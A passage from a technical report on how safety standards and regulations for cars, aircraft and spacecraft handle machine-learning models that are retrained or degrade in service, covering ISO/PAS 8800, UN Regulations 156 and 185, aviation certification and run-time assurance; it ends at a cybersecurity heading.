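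ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. It also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements that would keep the risk acceptably low in every case, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. For each project, the manufacturer instead writes an assurance argument that explains why the AI elements are safe and cites the evidence.

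The AI safety life cycle starts with safety requirements passed down from the whole vehicle and continues through design, data collection, testing, safety analysis and operation. Engineers use a training dataset to fit the model, a validation dataset to compare candidates and a separate dataset for the final verification. The dataset life cycle must account for weaknesses that engineers discover after deployment, so field data from vehicles in service can lead to changes in the other datasets.

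Clause 14 covers measures during operation, including collecting field data, evaluating risks found in the field and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. It also covers retraining, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment, so the evidence for the old model does not automatically apply to a retrained one. But the specification is voluntary, so it cannot require a manufacturer to go back to an authority.

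### A stop-sign detector from requirement to fog test

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to a camera system that detects traffic signs for a self-driving vehicle. It derives three requirements for the model from the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. The model must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, avoid false detections in more than 99% of frames without a stop sign, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

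With these figures, the rest of the vehicle has to handle many detection errors. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour, so a false-detection rate of 1% would allow 1,080 false stop signs an hour. Hawkins expects the decision software to combine several frames and suggests it could also use the vehicle's GPS position.

The 95% requirement also allows a detector to miss one sign in 20 completely, provided it detects the others in every frame. The vehicle would then drive through a junction without stopping. A detector that misses an occasional frame of every sign can meet the same requirement, but the vehicle would still stop. A manufacturer monitoring this detector in service should therefore count missed signs as well as missed frames.

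Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. Engineers have to justify this threshold, because mAP measures how well predicted boxes overlap the true ones in the image, not how many metres off a sign's estimated position is. A retrained model could still score 0.90 while missing more signs if it raised fewer false alarms, so engineers also need to repeat the three original checks.

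The model must reach 0.90 across set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. Each factor has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires data for every combination that can occur. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. If every combination were possible, there would be an average of about 30 images per combination, which is fewer than one for each class of sign. Hawkins fills some of the gaps with synthetic fog, rain and glare.

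The images come from German roads and a different camera, although the vehicle is meant for Britain. Engineers remove the signs that Britain does not use, and Hawkins considers the two cameras comparable. But British signs mostly stand on the other side of the road, so some data drift would probably occur on the model's first day in service.

People who did not develop the model build the verification dataset and include difficult cases, such as obscured signs in fog and low light. The chosen model's score stays above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the testing tool's scale. The requirement includes high fog, but the example does not give the corresponding haze level. Hawkins mentions that engineers who find such a limit could ask that the system operate only up to a certain level of fog.

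The example covers one pass through the life cycle and stops at verification, before the vehicle enters service. Its argument depends on facts that can change, including the condition of the camera, the design of British signs and the frequency of dense fog. To continue the example under clause 14, the manufacturer would need to choose a measurement for each of these and decide which values would require it to review the argument. A map of known stop signs could help with some of these measurements, because if a car passes a mapped sign without detecting it, either the car missed the sign or the map is wrong.

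### UN Regulation 156 and a retrained model

UN Regulation 156 makes some of this record-keeping compulsory. It requires a manufacturer to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for assessing, documenting and delivering updates. An approval authority, or a technical service it appointed, audits the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. UN Regulation 155 has a similar arrangement for cybersecurity.

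The regulation also defines an identifier called the RX software identification number (RXSWIN), where X is the number of another regulation. For example, the software behind an approval under Regulation 79, which covers steering, has an R79SWIN. An inspector can read this identifier from the car, and the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions that belong to it.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to release the retrained pedestrian detector from the regression example, which was better overall but worse on wet roads at night. The detector controls automatic emergency braking, which has its own approval under UN Regulation 152. The manufacturer's procedures have to include these steps:

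1. Identify the new software version, the hardware it runs on and the data that prove the file is intact, such as a checksum.
2. Find out which other systems depend on the detector, such as adaptive cruise control.
3. Assess whether the update changes any parameter that defines an approved system or that formed part of its approval.
4. Assess whether the update adds, alters or enables functions compared with the approved vehicle. The manufacturer has to consider whether the approval documents need changing and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle.
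5. Assess whether the update affects any other system that the car needs for safe operation.
6. Identify the cars that should receive the update and confirm that it is compatible with their configuration.
7. Record the purpose of the update, the systems it affects, the conclusions about approval and a confirmation that engineers have verified and validated it.

If a software update affects an approval, the manufacturer has to contact the approval authority before releasing it. The authority may accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for further tests, and the update may need an extended or new approval. If the manufacturer concludes that the update affects no approval, it can release the update on its own responsibility, without the authority checking it first. The authority can inspect the manufacturer's reasoning later.

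The retrained detector may do at least as well as the old version in Regulation 152's pedestrian tests, which take place on a dry road in good light. The manufacturer could repeat the tests, pass them and conclude that the approval still stands. Regulation 156 requires confirmation that the update has been through verification and validation, but it does not limit negative flips or list slices to test. It would not by itself prevent the manufacturer from sending every car an update that performs worse on wet nights.

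The manufacturer has to change the RXSWIN only if a modification leads to an extension or a new approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run different versions of the detector, and an investigator would need the manufacturer's register to find out which version each car had.

For over-the-air updates, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state if installation fails. This protects against an interrupted download, but not against a model that installs correctly and then performs badly. The seven steps also don't apply when driving conditions change but the software stays the same. For example, if a frozen detector starts missing people in its first winter, Regulation 156 does not require an assessment.

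### The 2026 rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules that cover changes in the world after deployment. They apply only to automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain (ODD). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 has similar content but belongs to a separate agreement, which also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States.

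Neither set took immediate effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected entry into force in roughly one month, but the legal timetable for Regulation 185 is longer. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object, it will count as adopted and enter into force after six months, at about the end of January 2027. The global regulation depends on national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road-safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it, and that a country that finds it cannot do so tells the UN forum why.

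The rules require the manufacturer to have a safety management system that covers the automated driving system throughout development and operation. An auditor checks whether the manufacturer has working procedures, such as those for investigating a near miss and correcting its cause. The manufacturer also needs a safety case for the particular system, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

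Simulation counts as evidence only if the manufacturer can show that it is credible. The draft covered this in great detail, and according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an association of car makers and suppliers, some provisions even covered the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation tools. An update can also weaken this evidence. If engineers validated the simulated camera against an old lens, they have to show that it represents the new lens before they use it to test a new model.

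The approval authority reviews the management system and the safety case and can run confirmatory tests. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, suggests that the assessor choose test scenarios based on the safety claims. The tests can be virtual and can take place inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. The United Kingdom's representative explained in a discussion recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that only the authority that grants the approval has to meet the regulation's competence requirements. Countries that recognise the approval therefore rely on the skill of another country's assessors.

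After approval, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes a draft with three levels of reporting. The manufacturer promptly notifies the authorities of critical occurrences, reports on significant and critical events within a short period, and sends periodic reports on broader trends. Slow deterioration is most likely to show up in the periodic reports, because a model can get worse for months without causing a serious crash.

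Event counts need to be compared with distance driven. If a fleet has 12 serious events in one quarter and 18 in the next, but its mileage doubles, the rate has fallen by a quarter. Consumer Reports wants any American version of the rules to require mileage data and to record whether the vehicle had left its ODD. Counts also depend on which events must be reported. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to using a tow-away as a sign of severity, because minor damage to a sensor can leave an automated car undrivable. A new model with more fragile sensors could then produce more reports without being more dangerous.

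It is also unclear how much deterioration is too much. SAE, an engineering society, proposed guidance under which a degradation in system capabilities counts as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one within the declared operational design domain (ODD). This is sensible, since a slightly dirtier lens may not endanger anyone. But the proposal gives no numerical threshold, so two manufacturers with the same data could reach different conclusions.

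Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, because they reveal a problem only after it has caused harm. The European Commission has proposed adding leading indicators, which track warning signs such as near misses and risky driving. In research it presented in October 2026, following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision did so with 0.832 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The data covered 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes involving human drivers. How early these measures would reveal a deteriorating automated system remains to be tested.

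### Updates after approval

The drafting group considers the treatment of updates unfinished. In May 2026, a month before the vote, its topics for future work included "system updates and thresholds" and the practical implementation of in-service monitoring. A threshold would separate updates that a manufacturer may release on its own from those that need the authority's attention. Without an agreed threshold, the retrained detector could count as a minor change in one country and a major one in another.

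Extending the ODD causes similar difficulty. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained in February 2026 that the draft did not make clear how a manufacturer should manage changes to the ODD after certification. For example, a system approved for dry roads might receive an update that allows it to drive in rain, where it could fail in ways that nobody checked for at the original approval.

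The link between monitoring and approval also needs improvement. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed explicit procedures under which problems found in service would lead to corrective action and a review of the approval. It also proposed an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, which a bad update could cause within days.

Manufacturers' monitoring may miss problems in individual cars, such as a badly worn lens. Many countries already inspect cars regularly, but these inspections are not designed for complex driver assistance or automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The same article describes safety assessment of such systems in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". A European research project, CERTAIN, is developing a monitoring and reporting system to address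 this.

Authorities may also have to make their first decisions without finished guidance. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the document that explains how to interpret the rules is due for possible adoption in March 2027. That would be about two months after Regulation 185 enters into force. The guidance creates no new obligations, so a manufacturer could satisfy the regulation in another way even after the guidance is finished.

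### Audited arguments or fixed tests

The 2026 rules rely mainly on audits and arguments. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Sidley's article *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts the safety case with a single, clear-cut measure of performance.

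This approach adapts well to new designs. A regulator can write a fixed test for emergency braking, because the task is narrow and a dummy can stand in for a pedestrian. An automated car in a city meets far more situations than any list of tests can cover, and a manufacturer that knows the list can train its model to pass. Some new systems use one AI model for the whole task, from camera image to driving decision. Such a car has no separate pedestrian detector to test, but a manufacturer can write a safety case for any design. Japan has asked the drafting group to consider whether these end-to-end systems need their own requirements, partly because it is hard to trace the cause of an accident in a single large model.

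Safety cases also suit products that change. Consumer Reports welcomes the combination of a management system and a safety case because it could keep safety claims current as the software and the operating domain develop. A test passed before the first sale can't do this unless someone repeats it.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, objects that regulating processes sets no minimum level of safety performance, and that the outcome depends on the judgment of the people involved, even with third-party review. It also criticises the central requirement that the system drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, because the draft gave no baseline for such a driver and no method of showing that a system matches one.

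Consumer Reports agrees that this benchmark needs objective criteria, but it asks for independent verification. It fears that otherwise a safety case would become a paperwork exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. The Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to cover complex real traffic. It prefers measurable criteria for particular scenarios, which manufacturers could use to certify their own vehicles. But it says systems cannot meet the draft's absolute requirement that their driving behaviour cause no collisions, given stopping distances, blocked sensors and the behaviour of other people.

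A fixed test is especially useful for a model that changes over time because an authority can repeat it. The results show whether version nine is better or worse than version one, and whether one manufacturer's car does better than another's. Safety cases are harder to compare because they may use different metrics and conditions. But a model that has become worse only on wet nights would still pass a fixed test held on a dry road in good light. And by the rule of three, a system that passes 100 independent scenarios could still fail up to 3% of similar ones.

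The two methods can work together. A safety case could state a metric, a limit, a period and a set of conditions for each important claim, and the authority could repeat a standard set of tests after every significant update. Confirmatory testing already gives the authority a way to run these tests, although it would need some scenarios that the manufacturer has not seen.

Proposals since the spring would make some parts of the draft less specific and others more specific. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on testing how a system falls back to a safer state when it cannot continue. The proposal removed references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing the sample size, and encouraged manufacturers to justify their own choice of scenarios. In October the Commission proposed objective, measurable criteria for classifying events in service. The United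 Kingdom found that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements, and asked whether the assessment section should be aligned with the rest, simplified or removed. An authority would find it hard to enforce a requirement without such a provision.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly through defect investigations and recalls once the vehicles are on the road. In July 2026 the agency began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on safety cases and continuous safety monitoring after deployment. The public can comment until July 2027.

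## What aircraft and spacecraft approval requires

Aviation authorities approve a design, and every aircraft built from it must match it. For a machine-learning model, this means the developer freezes the parameters, shows that the learning process was sound, and treats every later version as a change to an approved design. The procedures for changes long predate these models and were designed for software in which an engineer can identify the altered lines of code.

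### A change to an approved design

Developers usually follow DO-178C for airborne software and ARP4754B for whole aircraft and their systems. Authorities accept both documents as ways of showing compliance, though neither is law. The amount of work depends on the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Machine learning in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
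| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | EASA does not yet accept it |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | EASA does not yet accept it |
| C | Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | 62 | Highest level in the draft aviation standard |
| D | Minor, such as a slight increase in workload | 26 | One neural network has an agreed method of compliance in the United States |

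When engineers modify approved software, DO-178C requires them to find every area the change affects. They can follow how data and execution flow through the program, check its timing, and trace altered lines to the requirements they implement. They then verify the affected areas again. Under ARP4754B, engineers assess the change's effects on the whole aircraft, including whether it affects other systems or makes a failure more serious than the safety assessment assumed.

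European and American rules also classify changes to a type design as minor or major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and in Europe an approved design organisation can approve it without the authority reviewing it first. As under UN Regulation 156 for road vehicles, a lot depends on the manufacturer's own judgment.

### When every weight has changed

If a manufacturer retrains an approved runway detector on images from ten more airports but keeps the network's design, the usual analyses detect almost no change. The program still performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions, so its data flow, execution order and timing are unchanged. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that tracing doesn't work either, because nobody can link a single weight to a requirement. They add that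 structural coverage, the share of the code that tests exercise, is not very informative for a neural network. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100%.

A detector with new weights could give a different answer for any image. A file of weights resembles the data files covered by a provision in DO-178C, which change a program's behaviour without changing its code. Engineers may verify such a file separately from the code only if they can verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. They can do this for a table of flap settings, but not for millions of weights and a practically unlimited number of images.

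The affected part therefore has to be larger than a line of code or a single weight. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides on the draft standard, introduces the machine learning constituent for this purpose. It consists of one or more models and the data processing they need, which engineers assure as a single entity. If the weights change, the sensible reading is that the whole constituent is affected. Neighbouring software needs new tests only if it relies on something in the constituent's output that has changed.

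Applied to the runway detector, this gives roughly the following division.

| Change | Evidence that can usually stay | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, same network design | Code coverage, timing, hardware tests | Accuracy in every condition, robustness, match between trained and installed model, system tests |
| New onboard computer, same weights | Training records, requirements | Timing, hardware tests, match between trained and installed model, system tests |
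| New camera, same weights | Code coverage, training records | Proof that the old images represent the new camera, accuracy in every condition |
| More airports, same weights | Code coverage, timing, hardware tests | Definition of the domain, hazard assessment, accuracy at the new airports |

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects an impact analysis after any change to the computer that runs the model or to the development environment, even if the model has not been retrained, and earlier approval does not carry over automatically. They also explain that engineers must wait until after integration to check that the installed model matches the trained one, because testing individual pieces of software or hardware cannot confirm this.

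Explanations of a model's behaviour may need renewing too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a method that breaks a landing model's internal values into features and separates those that describe content from those that describe only visual style. On a benchmark, the method selected about 34 features, 78% of them about content. A reviewer could use this to check that the model relies on content rather than style. But retraining from different starting values could produce different features, and the paper lists stability across such retraining as a question still to be analysed.

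Regulators partly make up for the loss of traceability with learning assurance. EASA defines this as the planned and systematic actions that show developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and can cope with new inputs. Developers document where the data came from, how people labelled them and how each training run went, so that an auditor can trace any version of the model back to the raw images. They also test the model on data it has not seen and try to bound how much worse it could perform in service than in testing.

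Much of this work carries over to a retrained version, since the same team can use the same procedures. But those procedures can produce a different network, as Yan and colleagues showed with two networks that differed despite being equally accurate. An auditor with only their process records would have found little to tell the two networks apart.

### A draft standard and its either-or rule

The joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, is writing what should become the common standard for machine learning in aviation. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. In August 2025 the committee was working from a seventh draft and aimed to publish in June 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found the standard still unpublished on 2 October 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a new target of 31 December 2026. The first ballot at SAE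 alone produced about 1,800 comments, which may help explain the delay. The use cases and supporting information have a target date of 30 June 2027, so early users will probably have to apply the standard for six months without them.

The first issue covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not adapt in service, up to level C or the equivalent for air traffic management. Engineers still start with a hazard assessment of the function, and they cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. The committee has left human factors and information security to separate documents. A second issue is to cover other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

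The committee's slides treat a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. A qualified model can still have open problem reports, which are records of known faults that the developer has judged acceptable. The committee also equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and staying within an accepted level of error, so a detector that finds 98.1% of runways is correct if the requirement is 98%.

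Drift makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose this detector finds 99% of runways in clear air and 90% in haze, and a tenth of the test images show haze, which gives the 98.1%. Some years later wildfires are more common, a quarter of approaches take place in haze, and the detector finds only 96.75% of runways. It still gives the same answer to every image as on the day of approval. Whether it is still correct depends on whether the requirement refers to the test set or to the flights it actually makes. Engineers could avoid most of this ambiguity by setting a separate limit for haze, since the mix of conditions would no longer matter.

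### Recording and reassessment in Europe

EASA's concept paper addresses the period after approval more directly. Applicants have to decide which data to record, then use them for a continuous safety assessment against metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods they set beforehand. Bezzecchi and colleagues give three purposes for the recordings: monitoring whether the system is used safely, supporting the applicant's continuous safety assessment, and helping investigators after an accident or incident.

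These purposes need different data. An investigator needs everything from the last minutes of one flight, while an engineer looking for drift needs a little from each of thousands of flights. Nobody can keep all the data, because a single uncompressed full-HD colour camera at 30 frames per second produces about 670 gigabytes an hour. The record should always include a small random sample of ordinary images for engineers to label.

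The committee's either-or rule is compatible with EASA's continuous assessment. The rule covers the status of a particular version, and the assessment covers whether the assumptions behind that status still hold. Aviation already treats other parts this way. If cracks appear in service, the authority can order airlines to replace an engine component that met every requirement at approval. The rule and the assessment would conflict only if a manufacturer took "correct and qualified" as permanent and concluded that an unchanged model needs no monitoring. The draft concentrates on development, so a manufacturer that follows only the draft could easily draw that conclusion.

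European law may slowly settle the matter. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The notice responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, which sets the requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and described the notice as the first part of a two-stage proposal.

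Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that future aviation rules must take the act's Section 2 requirements into account. These include automatic logging and consistent accuracy throughout a system's life. The duty to monitor a product after sale is in a different chapter of the act, so Article 108 alone does not extend it to aviation. A monitoring duty for aviation is more likely to come from the concept paper, because the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* name Issue 2 of that paper as the basis for the new rules.

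General specifications also need to be incorporated into the rules for each domain. The terms of reference list the regulations EASA intends to amend, including the initial airworthiness regulation, which governs changes to approved designs, and the continuing airworthiness regulation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes NPA 2025-07 as a first step, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to cover the separate domains. EASA (2026) does not include a second proposal in the list of its recent AI documents in a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Until that proposal appears, Europe has no rule written specifically for manufacturers that retrain an approved model.

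EASA suggests in the same paper that authorities ask how an applicant will detect and manage data drift and declining performance after deployment. Authorities could ask this now, although a discussion paper does not set requirements. EASA can also set conditions for individual projects. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager expected an AI-based traffic detection system to undergo continuous safety assessment in service.

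### The American route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates learned systems, whose parameters no longer change, from learning systems, which continue to adapt. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's first approvals will cover only learned systems. Where existing methods don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method of compliance in a document called an issue paper.

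Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins described the network's design, operational domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed to a method of compliance at level D. The network was only a small part of a larger program, but the FAA did not relax any requirement for that reason.

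Stability was relatively easy to check in this case because the original algorithm can supply the correct answer for any flight, so engineers could compare the network with it on the ground for as long as they liked. Camera-based functions have no such reference. Even in this case, if the engines wore and burned more fuel than the algorithm assumes, the algorithm and the network would both be wrong, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

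The FAA has doubts about the joint standard because it concentrates on how developers build a model, and the FAA would rather see evidence about the model that ends up in the aircraft. It has told industry which properties it wants applicants to address:

- how closely the output agrees with the expected output
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operational domain
- the expected error in service
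- a statistical level of confidence
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

This list suits retrained models because engineers can measure the same properties in every version and compare the results. It is less useful against drift, since an estimate of expected error applies only to flights that resemble the data used to make it. An applicant seeking approval on both sides of the Atlantic will need both this evidence and records of the development process. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, warn that this duplication could make machine learning too expensive for aircraft. Their employers would benefit from a single process, but the cost they describe is real.

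The FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) evaluates current methods of verifying machine learning and finds that they need to handle model uncertainty better. It recommends new standards and certification processes, and further research on real-time monitoring. The work ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so it predates the latest drafts. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review that similarly found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural restrictions each meet only some of the certification objectives, and that no single method suffices at every level.

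The June report also examines run-time assurance, an architectural safeguard. *GURU* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture of 2001. In this design, a complex, not fully verified component controls the system, and a simpler, verified module takes over when the system nears the edge of its safe envelope. This is attractive for updates because, if the safeguard can keep the aircraft safe whatever the model does, engineers can retrain the model without verifying the safeguard again.

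Drift then mostly reduces availability. A model that gets worse triggers the fallback more often, so the number of takeovers is a useful warning. But the safeguard needs the aircraft's position. If it relies on the runway position from the learned detector, an error in that position can make a dangerous approach look safe. A second copy of the same detector would not help, because it would produce the same error.

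Some researchers are already working beyond level C. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA report from July 2026, applies the Overarching Properties to a level A system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. These three broad properties replace a long list of objectives. Developers must define the right behaviour, build a system that behaves that way in foreseeable conditions, and show that anything extra in it is harmless. The argument has to cover drift because developers must say which future conditions are foreseeable and covered by the evidence. The system is a research example and does not mean that the FAA would approve one like it.

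### From one image to the whole fleet

Continuous assessment works best on several timescales at once, because different kinds of deterioration show up in different places.

| Timescale | What engineers compare | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | The input or output with set limits | Fog, an unfamiliar scene, an inconsistent runway shape | A confident error on a familiar scene |
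| One flight | Successive estimates with satellite navigation | A detector that loses the runway for several seconds | An error in a database that both use |
| One aircraft over months | Recent flights with its own early flights | A clouding lens or a loose camera mount | A fault present since delivery |
| The fleet | Airports, seasons and software versions | New runway lighting or a bad update | A single aircraft in poor condition |

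The three monitors that Dario and colleagues tested on landing images work at the shortest timescale, where the response has to be automatic. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes another monitor, which derives the limits of the operational domain from recorded data and checks whether the system is still within them. Its developers hope it will give a warning before the system leaves the domain. Such a monitor can support EASA's continuous assessment, but it would not detect the extra haze in the earlier example if haze was part of the approved domain.

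An example shows why the longer timescales need to be separate. Suppose 100 aircraft each make four approaches a day, and the detector normally fails on 1% of approaches. Engineers identify the failures by comparison with satellite navigation, and accept an average of one false alarm per 10,000 approaches. New lighting at many airports then raises the failure rate to 2% for every aircraft. Detecting this increase takes about 2,350 approaches, according to Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's formula for the shortest detection delay. The fleet makes that many in six days, while one aircraft would need more than a year and a half.

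Suppose instead that one aircraft has a worn lens and its failure rate rises to 4%. This would be detectable in its own record after about 355 approaches, or three months. The fleet average would rise only from 1% to 1.03%, which would take about 14 years to detect. Both calculations assume that approaches are independent, which is optimistic when the same aircraft flies to the same hazy airport all week.

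The right response also depends on the timescale. The system can reject a single image, a mechanic can clean one lens, and an authority can prohibit the function's use at an airport until a new version is ready. Sending every aircraft a retrained model because one camera is dirty would be a mistake, and it would change the approved design.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that these measurements should feed back into the safety case. The safety case would link each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions that make the evidence valid, and monitors would record whether those assumptions still hold. Data from service could then strengthen or overturn a claim. The paper acknowledges that researchers still have to work out the rules for this.

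### Learning in service

A model that kept learning in the aircraft could adapt without waiting for a new release. It could adjust to the ageing of its own camera, which a single model for the whole fleet cannot do. It could also adapt to new runway lighting within days, while a retrained version may need months of verification, during which the approved model may be getting worse.

The first argument against letting each aircraft's model learn separately is that the fleet could no longer pool its flight hours as evidence of safety. Guidance for large aeroplanes treats a major failure, the worst effect at level C, as acceptable if it occurs no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take about 300,000 hours without such a failure. A fleet of 100 identical aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could collect those hours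 in one year. If every aircraft learned separately, the fleet would soon have 100 different models, and each would need 100 years. Authorities do not normally ask for this kind of proof for software, so the calculation only illustrates how much evidence would be lost.

A model also needs correct answers to learn from, and few are available in flight. A model that learns from its own predictions can become more confident in its mistakes. One that learns from recent flights can become less accurate in rare conditions, so a summer of clear weather could make it worse in snow. After an accident, investigators would have to reconstruct the model's exact parameters at that moment. An attacker could also try to influence what the model learns.

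*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) notes that sectors such as retail and entertainment adopted AI widely because failures there are not catastrophic. A shop can let a recommendation model adapt and undo the change if sales fall, but it would be unsafe to try out a new way of recognising runways during an approach with passengers on board.

For now, the evidence favours frozen models with faster releases. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes proposals to add shorter development cycles, borrowed from the software industry, to the traditional aviation development sequence while remaining compatible with certification. Limited adaptation may also be acceptable. If the system adjusts only image brightness, within a range that engineers have tested in advance, the model stays frozen and the possible behaviours stay few enough to check.

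Reinforcement learning is separate from learning in service, although people often confuse the two. Developers can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it like any other. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its concept paper that covers reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, with comments open until 12 August. Accepting reinforcement learning would not by itself mean accepting models that change in flight.

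### Spacecraft

Spacecraft have no general equivalent of the aircraft type certificate. In Europe, customers such as the European Space Agency write standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) into their contracts. ECSS published a machine learning handbook in November 2024, but its handbooks give guidance rather than requirements. The customer and the supplier therefore largely decide between themselves how much risk is acceptable for a particular model.

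Radiation can change a frozen model, because a charged particle that hits a memory chip can flip a single bit of a stored weight. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, a flip in the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which will probably ruin the output. A flip in the number's lowest bit changes it by less than one ten-millionth. Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage, because a flip can then change a weight by at most 128 steps, about half of the full range.

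Engineers can detect bits flipped by radiation by comparing a checksum of the model's weights with the original value, then repair them from a protected copy. They can also run three copies of the model and take the majority answer, since radiation rarely hits all three in the same place. Voting does not protect against drift, because three intact copies of an outdated model will give the same wrong answer.

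The camera also deteriorates. Besides the blurring described earlier, radiation gradually makes more pixels appear bright even in the dark, so the images drift away from those in the training set. Spacecraft have an advantage over cars here, because star positions are known precisely and engineers can use pictures of the sky to measure blur and faulty pixels throughout the mission. These pictures don't test whether the model still recognises a docking port, but engineers can apply the measured damage to labelled images on the ground.

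The radio link limits how quickly a spacecraft's model can be replaced. A network with 12 million parameters, stored at eight bits per parameter, takes up 96 million bits. Sending it over a command link of 4,000 bits per second takes 400 minutes. A spacecraft in low orbit with four ten-minute contacts a day would need ten days, not counting retransmissions. Sending only the differences saves little, because retraining usually changes almost every weight. The spacecraft also needs room to store both versions so that it can return to the old one if the new one fails.

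Engineers can shorten the upload by retraining only a small part of the network. If they change 10,000 weights in the last layer, the update takes 20 seconds to send. They still need to test the whole model, because every answer passes through the last layer. They can run the full regression tests on the ground before sending the update, using recent images from the spacecraft if the downlink has room for them.

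The narrow link is also a reason to let a spacecraft learn on board, and the risk to people is usually lower than in an airliner. But if the model learns badly, it may lose the ability to point the antenna at Earth, and then nobody can send a correction. Run-time assurance fits this situation well because a simple, verified controller can keep the antenna and solar panels pointed correctly while engineers find out what the model has learned. *GURU* cites recent work that applies run-time assurance to spacecraft autonomy.

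## Cybersecurity checks on updates, data and drift alarms

A spacecraft that receives new model weights by radio could receive weights that an attacker has altered, and cars and aircraft face the same danger. This matters for stability because a regression test is evidence only about the file that engineers tested. Attackers could also tamper with the field data that engineers use for retraining, or with the sensors whose readings a drift detector compares.

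### Matching the installed model to the tested one

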